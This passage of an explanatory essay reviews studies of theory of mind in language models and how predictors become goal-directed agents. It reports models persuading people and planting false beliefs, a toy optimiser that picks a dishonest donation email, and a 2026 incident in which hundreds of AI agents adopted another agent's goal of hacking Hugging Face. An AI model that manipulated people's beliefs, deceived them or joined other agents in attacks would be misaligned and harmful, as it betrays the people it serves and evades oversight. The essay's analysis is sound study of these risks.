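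Sahin and colleagues then extracted the signal for "out of date" from each kind of problem and added it to stories about beliefs. The signal from photographs shifted the answers by 23.2 units, slightly more than the signal from beliefs (20.9 units), and the signal from Python code shifted them by 15.6.

The same mechanism also handles computer code, so memorised stories about Sally and Anne are an unlikely explanation. But the researchers found no mechanism specific to minds. People do seem to have one, since a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

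A causal model of minds could still use general-purpose parts like these. The experiment tested only the part that compares a belief with the world and didn't cover desires or intentions. Its stories came from three simple templates, so Sahin and colleagues accept that a very abstract template might still solve them.

### What this means for the claim about agency

If the ability is real, it has appeared in systems trained mainly to predict text. That would count strongly against the goal claim, since predicting the next word doesn't require a model to bring about any outcome in the world. But nearly all the models in the recent tests had also learned to follow instructions, and GPT-5 had learned to reason at length before answering. Sahin and colleagues say their experiment can't show whether the heads they found developed during the original training or later. A model trained only to predict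 text would be much better evidence if it passed the tests for transfer and consistency.

If these models' ability to model intent is shallow, they are only weak evidence that subtle intent modelling can exist without agency, but that wouldn't show that it requires agency. GPT-4o's trouble with the film festival might be due to its size or training data, and nobody has shown that giving it goals would help. GPT-5 is a stronger player than the other models Sohail and colleagues tested, but it differs from them in too many ways for its success to settle the question.

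The evidence that the ability is shallow also comes mostly from older models. GPT-5.4, which Getachew and Saparov tested in March 2026, is among the newest with published scores on these tests, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The larger gap for intent modelling is that most of the tests ask about beliefs and supply the goal, or ask for a mental state without checking whether the model can predict behaviour from it. A test called SimpleToM targets the second problem. Models did badly when they had to reason about goals or desires, both in Getachew and Saparov's stories and in Muchovej and colleagues' two settings. A listener at the burning building has to infer what the speaker wants, and these tests give much weaker evidence that a language model can do that than that it can keep track of who saw the cat move.

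## From recognising a mental state to using it

In one story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the cashier. *SimpleToM* asks language models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to correctly state what someone believes, wants or intends. The other two test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that mental state to predict or judge behaviour.

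Neither covers functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to what one has inferred about another's mind. A shop assistant who knows about the mould and realises that Mary doesn't can stop her at the till. An assistant who wants to clear old stock can make the same inference and keep quiet. The three questions have the same right answers whatever the person answering wants, but what to do about Mary depends on the assistant's goal.

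### From what Mary knows to what she will do

SimpleToM has 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations in which someone lacks a piece of information. Language models wrote them, and three human annotators had to approve every part of each one. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might give a model a clue that the test is about minds. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

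In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave these stories to three small open models. In 99.4% of the stories, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that the character was unaware, but it correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. In most stories, it predicted that the character would act on information the character didn't have.

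Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to behaviour (missing capacity), or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when asked normally (unused competence). To test these explanations, they gave the model several kinds of help.

One was a reminder, in which the model first answered the question about awareness and the researchers put its answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour. Another was a solved example, a behaviour question from a similar story with its correct answer. The last was test-time training, which adds a small set of parameters to the model and adjusts them in three steps to make the solved example's answer more likely. The researchers reset them before each new question. The table shows Llama's scores.

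| Help given | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Solved example | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7% | 33.7% |

The reminder is the best evidence that Llama had competence it wasn't using, because it contains only the model's own answer to another question. Llama must already have had much of what it needed to predict Mary's behaviour from her ignorance.

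The solved example is weaker evidence. Every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact, so the right prediction is always what an unaware person would do, and a model could learn that pattern from one example without considering what Mary knows. An example that taught the model to consider her knowledge should also have improved its judgements, but they got worse. Test-time training has the same weakness, since training the extra parameters on the text of the stories without the answers hardly changed Llama's overall score.

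Saxena and colleagues conclude from such a recovery only that the ordinary test underestimates what a model can do with help. They don't conclude that the model already had all the necessary knowledge, since some of the help supplies information. A failure to recover doesn't prove that the capacity is missing, because another kind of help might have worked.

Even the reminder does part of the model's task, by picking out Mary's awareness as what matters. In a real shop, nobody would first ask the model whether Mary is aware. A model that can't tell which mental state is relevant lacks something that a good reader of intentions needs, although an engineer could partly make up for it by having a program ask the question every time.

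Another test, DynToM, uses stories that follow characters through five scenes, with questions about how their beliefs and feelings change. When the researchers supplied a table of the correct mental states in every scene, Llama's score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, so its difficulty went beyond failing to think of them.

The 99.4% should also be treated with some caution, because every character is unaware, so a model that always answers "no" to the awareness question gets full marks. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on that question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than a better understanding of people.

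The scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues asked models to reply with a letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each option. On the judgement question, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 23.4% in the first study to 74.0% in the second, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. In both studies, both models were much better at stating awareness than at predicting behaviour, so that gap is real, but its exact size means little.

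### The gap in larger models

Saxena and colleagues tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters, and a small model may fail because of a weakness that larger models don't have. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, some of them much larger, and gave them no special help.

| Model | Stating awareness | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
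| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 10% on a question with two answers can't come from guessing. Llama-3.1-405B nearly always called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, presumably because the crisps were mouldy. The word "reasonable" may partly explain this, since it can describe how a choice turns out as well as how sensible it was at the time. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than the models do.

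The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, so most of its errors seem to have come from not using an ability it already had. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Telling the models to think step by step usually helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the character knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. But the neighbour sees only a heavy toolbox and would more likely offer to help carry it.

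The reasoning models did better on judgement, although GPT-5 was still below chance. All of these models are older than today's strongest, so the scores don't show whether the gap persists.

### Why "applied" questions still test prediction

A system with no goals and no way of acting could predict what Mary will do and judge whether she was being reasonable. SimpleToM therefore separates two parts of understanding other people, but doesn't test whether understanding people is separate from acting on that understanding.

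A test can involve actions and still measure only prediction. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, simulated scenes in which one character says something like "Can you open the window?" They varied whether each character knew that the handle was broken. If only the listener knows, the listener should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the listener's most likely next action from four options, and it often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. This was again a prediction about someone else. To test whether a model acts on its predictions, researchers need to give it a goal.

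### Rock, paper, scissors against a predictable opponent

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the name "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what others will do, and measure it by how often the predictions are right. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that the best response to the other player would have earned minus the reward the player actually earned, added up over all rounds:

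regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r\*ₜ is the best response's reward in round t, and rₜ is the player's own. The first measure doesn't use the predictor's reward, but this definition of functional theory of mind requires a reward. This clearly separates modelling someone from pursuing a goal, at least conceptually.

In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, paper earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated how well each model would have done if it had responded sensibly to its own predictions.

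| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 70B could predict almost every move the other player made but played about as well as someone choosing at random. It is a base model, trained only to predict text, so nothing in its training rewarded winning. A predictor without goals would behave this way, making accurate predictions without using them to score points. But these predictions were trivial, because expecting another rock after fifty rocks doesn't require a theory of mind.

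The Chat version, which had further training to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive because such training favours interactive decisions over predicting text, but the difference in play is within the margin of error.

Some of the poor play had little to do with understanding the opponent. The researchers told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, which move was coming, and it still had a regret of 0.24. When they removed the record of earlier rounds, leaving only the scoring rules and the opponent's next move, its regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play. It apparently had trouble working out which move would win.

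DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, shows the reverse pattern, playing better than expected from its predictions. Together with Llama-2's results, this resembles a double dissociation, but there are simpler explanations. A player can beat an opponent that always plays rock by noticing that paper keeps winning, without predicting anything. The prediction score may also depend on the prompt format, since Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97% to 60% when the researchers presented the same task as a question and answer. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled had a regret of 0.91, close to that of random play.

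Stronger models probably don't share this basic weakness. In Sohail and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored higher than people did at rock-paper-scissors against programs harder to beat than these.

### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which success should depend on knowing what another player knows and wants. The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

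The target chooses C if the persuader reveals nothing, B if the persuader reveals everything, and A if the persuader reveals two particular facts and not the others. In one version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the other, this information is hidden, so the persuader has to ask for it or infer it from the conversation.

Moore and colleagues compared o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, with human persuaders. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answers questions truthfully, gives no other information and chooses strictly according to its values and the information it has. In the later experiments, the targets were people, first with values the researchers assigned and then with their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. Revealing six facts at random would persuade the program about 7.5% of the time.

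| Target | o3, mind visible | People, mind visible | o3, mind hidden | People, mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

When o3 could see what the program knew and valued, it succeeded about three times as often as people did. So it could turn a known mental state into an effective action, which Llama-2 couldn't do even in rock-paper-scissors. But o3 had trouble finding out what it hadn't been told. When this information was hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing too much lowers the chance of success because the extra facts make B look better.

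Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of how mental states produce choices, while o3 relies on learned associations. They also note that o3 may have trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it has learned, that it may do badly with a partner that says so little in return, and that the software that sorted messages into questions and disclosures may have made mistakes. People's scores are puzzling too, since they did no better when they could see the program's mental states than when they couldn't.

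The hidden version gives some support to the planning claim, because the persuader had to choose its questions to learn what the target wanted. This is a modest version of the argument that very good prediction sometimes requires experiments. However, a system that only interprets people could report that it doesn't know instead of asking.

With human targets, o3 succeeded far more often when their minds were hidden, although it asked fewer questions. When the targets had assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. People may volunteer information, tolerate irrelevant facts, or agree to the other player's choice when two proposals seem equally good. A system can therefore persuade people without modelling their minds well, so its success is poor evidence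 that it understands them.

The results with human targets are also less certain. The 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers discarded 182 games in the second experiment and 224 in the third because the target's initial choice didn't match the recorded values.

### Making somebody believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between recognising beliefs and producing them. Models answer questions about characters' beliefs and also try to bring those beliefs about. Each model acts in a simulated building where it can move characters and objects. The characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have observed.

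Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, then move the laptop to reception while she is away. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

Each task has a matching set of questions. A program writes a story that leads to the same situation, and the model has to say where everything is and what each character believes. It passes only if it gets every answer right. The human baseline came from 40 people who had passed two practice tasks. They moved the characters by dragging them on a screen and did not answer the questions. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

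| Player | Answered all the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at saying what characters believed but among the worst at acting to give them particular beliefs, so a model that can track beliefs can't necessarily manipulate them. However, the acting task is also harder for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. The player has to make several things true at once, and a later move can undo an earlier one.

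GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but often on different tasks. It passed both versions of 276 tasks, when we would expect about 269 if passing one were unrelated to passing the other. On 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs but failed the questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act may help them with tasks framed as actions. GPT-5 may also have been able to reason more when acting, because the limit on its reasoning applied to each step. When acting, it could also find its own simple route to the goal, whereas the questions required it to follow a story that the program had written.

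GPT-5 had largely closed this gap by 2025, so the gap is not a fixed property of language models, and it would be unwise to count on it to stop a system that understands people from manipulating them. Slater and colleagues did find that both models and people had more trouble bringing about false beliefs than true ones. Their tasks cover only beliefs, so they don't show whether a model could use what it infers about someone's desires or intentions equally well.

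### Where the connection fails

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives three possible reasons why a model might recognise a mental state but not use it. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it spontaneously, or it may represent other people's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may apply theory of mind only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. The reminder results fit this idea, since the reminder makes Mary's trip to the cashier look like one.

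No single explanation seems to cover every case. Llama-3's losses when it knew the opponent's next move suggest that it lacked the ability to work out which move wins. In the persuasion game, o3 used mental states well when it could see them but failed to seek them out when it couldn't.

Behaviour alone can't easily show whether a model represents a belief that doesn't affect its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues propose changing the model's internal representation of another player's belief while it plays a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. If the model uses that representation to choose its moves, its next move should change, even though nobody has asked it what the other player thinks. As far as they know, nobody had done this experiment by October 2026.

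The studies of acting are better evidence about the skills involved than about the goal claim, because the researchers gave every model a goal. A model that tries to win and plays badly is a poor agent, but it still has a goal. A system meant only to advise may not need functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should generally test for it, but they accept that literal theory of mind is enough when people want insight from a system and intend to make the decisions themselves.

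## How a predictor is turned into an agent

Llama-2 70B predicted almost every move its opponent made at rock-paper-scissors but still played about as badly as someone choosing at random. One extra line of code that plays whatever beats the predicted move would have fixed this. The combined system would play to win, even though the model was not trained to win and the added line contains no information about opponents.

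### Three emails

Suppose a charity has three drafts of an email to a donor. A predictor estimates the probability that the donor will give money as 0.20 after reading the first, 0.35 after the second and 0.50 after the third. Its estimates would be the same if the person using it wanted the donor to refuse. A programmer then adds code that sends the draft with the highest probability.

This one instruction makes the whole system goal-directed, so that it pursues donations as well as predicting them. It sends the third draft because that draft is the most likely to bring in a donation, and it would send the first if news about the donor made that one the most likely. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in the instruction would produce a system that avoids donations, with the same predictor. Neither system is close to being a general agent, since it can only choose among three drafts.

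The charity could also ask the predictor what a successful fundraiser would have sent. This is called conditioning on success, and it gives a different answer. Suppose fundraisers usually choose the three drafts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a fundraiser who got a donation had sent the first draft is

(0.6 × 0.20) / (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.12 / 0.275 ≈ 0.44

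| Draft | Chance of a donation | Share of all fundraisers | Share of successful fundraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| Second | 35% | 30% | 38% |
| Third | 50% | 10% | 18% |

The worst draft is the most common among successful fundraisers because so many people send it. A system that picks drafts at random in the proportions of the last column gets a donation 31% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the average fundraiser and 50% for the code that picks the highest number.

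Imitating success keeps a system close to what people do, which limits how well it performs but also how badly it behaves. Suppose a fourth draft falsely says that the donor's late mother had promised the money. It works 70% of the time, but only one fundraiser in a thousand would send it. The maximising system sends it every time, while the imitating system sends it about once in 400 times.

### Putting a model in a loop

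The code that sends the email is a very small scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model, acts on its outputs and feeds back the results. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness and define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the answer, runs any tool called in the answer, records what happened and calls the model again. It can repeat this until the task is finished, without a person guiding each step.

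In the email system, anyone who reads the code can see the goal. In most scaffolds for language models, the goal is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Book a venue for forty people in May." The model writes the next step, such as a search for venues. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. So the model largely chooses the actions, and the scaffold supplies memory and a way to carry them out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping the agency in code that people can audit and using a predictor that has no goals of its own.

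Engineers have also turned predictors into agents by conditioning them on results. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues introduced Decision Transformer, which learns from records of play in which each move is labeled with the reward the player went on to collect. To make it play well, the user sets the label to a high reward, and the model predicts the moves of a player who goes on to collect that much.

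This can go wrong when luck affects the result. Suppose half of all players accept a guaranteed £50, and the other half choose a ticket with a 1% chance of paying £100. Everybody who won £100 chose the ticket. A system asked to continue the record of a player who gets £100 will therefore choose the ticket and win £1 on average.

### Training on results

In current practice, the most important way to turn a predictor into an agent is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model tries things and training makes whatever worked more likely. A simple version shows how this differs from conditioning once. The model sends many emails, using each kind as often as fundraisers do. It is then trained to imitate the emails that brought donations, and the process repeats.

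After one round, the model sends the three original drafts in the proportions 44%, 38% and 18%, as before. The next round starts from these new proportions, so each round multiplies a draft's share by its success rate again. The third draft, which has the highest success rate, reaches 64% after five rounds and 92% after ten, so repeatedly imitating success comes close to maximising it.

If the dishonest fourth draft is available, its share grows from 0.1% to 21% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty. This kind of training can turn a behaviour that almost no human would choose into the norm.

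Developers use more elaborate methods, which often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs by how much people would prefer them.

A model trained this way still produces a probability for each possible next token. But training has selected its outputs for their results, so calling it "just a next-token predictor" no longer settles whether it has goals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses levels of description, because at the level where an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensation.

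### What a base model learns about authors

Base models have not had this later training, so they are the best language models for testing whether a system can model intent without having goals.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting a document well requires some idea of who wrote it and why. Its first example is an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both, including the contradictions. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

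The network learned to infer the author's type. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time. Without a chosen starting state, it produced roughly equal numbers of articles that fitted type A, type B, and only type O. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because it has no single consistent view of its tiny world.

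Andreas also describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data didn't include star ratings, but one artificial neuron tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative and matched the ratings 92% of the time. Setting that neuron high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

In another experiment, a language model answered questions that people often get wrong. It answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt introduced a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Describing the author's aims was enough to change how the model used the information it had learned.

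These examples are narrow, as Andreas says, and wanting to praise a pair of trousers is a simple intention. They still suggest that a system can learn to infer aims from text without being given aims of its own. They are less reassuring about how people might use such a system, because the number that tracks a writer's attitude in the review network also controls the attitude of the text the network produces. Somebody can make the network write as if it had a particular aim just by setting that number.

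The pseudonymous writer janus gave a related account in 2022, calling such models "simulators". The model is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, and the authors and characters it produces are like the inhabitants. An inhabitant may have a plan, but the laws don't make it more likely to succeed. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what a base model wants, because it can continue an honest person's diary as easily as a swindler's.

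Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting somebody can take more intelligence than being like them. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, a person can make a mistake without understanding it, but a predictor does better if it can anticipate the mistake.

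Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on human text must stop at human ability. It is less informative about what such a model is like inside. One reader of the essay pointed out that a model trained to predict could still be a simulator. For the thesis about intent, the argument mostly supports the claims about knowledge and planning, since predicting a chess master's next move may require finding that move, but it doesn't show that the predictor wants either player to win.

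### Planning a rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, plans while it writes (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a copy of parts of the model out of "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

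In one test, the model wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its line ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Similar changes elsewhere in the couplet had no effect.

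"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples were chosen from the successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a base model, so its planning might come from later training. However, looking ahead can help a model predict text. For example, to choose between "a" and "an", it needs some idea of the next word.

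This supports a modest version of the planning claim. The model chose the earlier words in the line partly because they led to a rhyme, which is a small amount of goal-direction. But the rhyme was an outcome in the model's own text, and the experiment gives no sign that the model was trying to affect the reader.

### General agents need world models

A mathematical proof gives a stronger reason to connect understanding with agency. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

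Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n stages, or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but on every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to recover each estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than

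√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is only half as successful as the best possible agent at goals 101 stages long, the estimate will be within 0.1 of the truth.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door on 30% of pulls. The agent's goal is for the door to open either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times, and it must commit to one of these with its first action. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k reaches about 30. Whoever sets the goals can infer the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches. An agent that had learned nothing about the lever could switch at the right point only by luck.

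In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate world models from them, and the average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, such as the email system. That system always sends the best draft, but its choice doesn't reveal whether the draft has a 50% chance of success or a 5% chance. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction. The main theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in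 a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

The claim that modelling intent requires general agency depends on the converse of the theorem, that any system with a good enough model must be an agent. The theorem doesn't establish this, and it leaves open the possibility that a system could have such a model without acting on it.

A world model alone determines neither a goal nor behaviour, as the paper's comparison with earlier work shows. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse planning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model. The paper's new result derives the world model from behaviour and goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives two mathematical descriptions of an agent. One adds a utility function to a world model, and the other adds a probability distribution that represents the goal.

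The theorem gives more support to Loosemore's claim that power requires understanding. If an agent's goals depend on how people respond, it would have to learn to predict those responses. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it could predict what people do without knowing what they want.

Richens and colleagues also point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, without further experience. Once a predictor has such a model, somebody can turn it into an agent by adding an objective and a planner. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that recent "world-action models" blur the boundary between predicting the world and generating actions.

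### Tools that become agents

Much of the dispute that Karnofsky began in 2012, when he suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, was about whether people would take this short step from predictor to agent. K. Eric Drexler developed a similar proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. One service might translate, another might design a component, and others might develop new services. No single system would need to pursue long-term goals across all of them.

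Yudkowsky thinks that leaving the last step to humans gives little protection when the plans are powerful. To recommend a plan, the tool has to search for plans that score well. If the score leaves out something people care about, the recommended plan may be harmful, and a human who doesn't see the problem would do just as much harm by carrying it out. For example, the email system would hardly be safer if a busy employee had to click "send" but didn't check the dishonest draft first.

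Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons why tools would lose out to agents. First, having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. Second, agents should be better even at prediction, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

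The second argument resembles the supplement's point about experiments and magnets, and it supports the planning claim more than the goal claim. A system can choose a search because the result should make its answer more accurate, without preferring any particular answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on this distinction. It allows the scaffold to run searches, but better prediction should be the only measure of success for any learned part that selects them.

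The economic argument has held up well. Companies could have sold language models only as tools that display answers, but they put great effort into making them act. The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues is entirely about language models that act, and covers assistants for shopping, flight operations, medicine and trading. One measure of such agents is the "time horizon", which *Math for AI safety* defines as the highest task difficulty at which a system succeeds about half the time. It tracks what an agent can get done but includes no definition of a goal.

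These agents don't always get their goals directly from a person. *Math for AI safety* describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and hundreds of other AI agents adopted it.

This shows that a predictor can be built separately from any agent and still become part of one in use, because people have strong reasons to connect the parts. It doesn't show that tools have to become agents. Developers chose to add scaffolds and to train models on the results of their own actions, and people still use language models as tools, for example to translate letters.

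### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is, which would help to show when a predictor has become an agent. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the side with cheese 80% of the time. An observer who thinks the mouse moves at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average logarithmic score of −0.69. An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can use the noisily rational rule from inverse planning. With the best value of β, this observer scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse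 that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always goes away from it both score the maximum of 0.69.

On this measure, the system that sends the best of three emails scores log 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three options. But a broken program that sends the third draft to everybody would get the same score with this donor. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to include donors who prefer other drafts, just as Shah had to change the rules of noughts and crosses.

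A low score on this measure may also just reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a ruler that gives noisy readings. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate one block's height when that is its only job. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a model with that accuracy should average 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it has achieved 2 cm of the expected 3 cm improvement, so its score is 2/3.

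Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. The results suggest that a model can have an ability without fully using it for the goal it is given. However, combining several subtasks may itself be an ability, which testing each subtask separately wouldn't measure.

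*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. An observer has to choose a description of the goal before measuring anything, and several descriptions may predict the mouse equally well. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and it might not want the cheese if it had to wait until tomorrow. If there are two mice, each may act on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score describes how well a model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone.

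Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, hoped that goal-directed systems would have distinctive internal features. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks only sorted points into two groups and didn't have to pursue anything.

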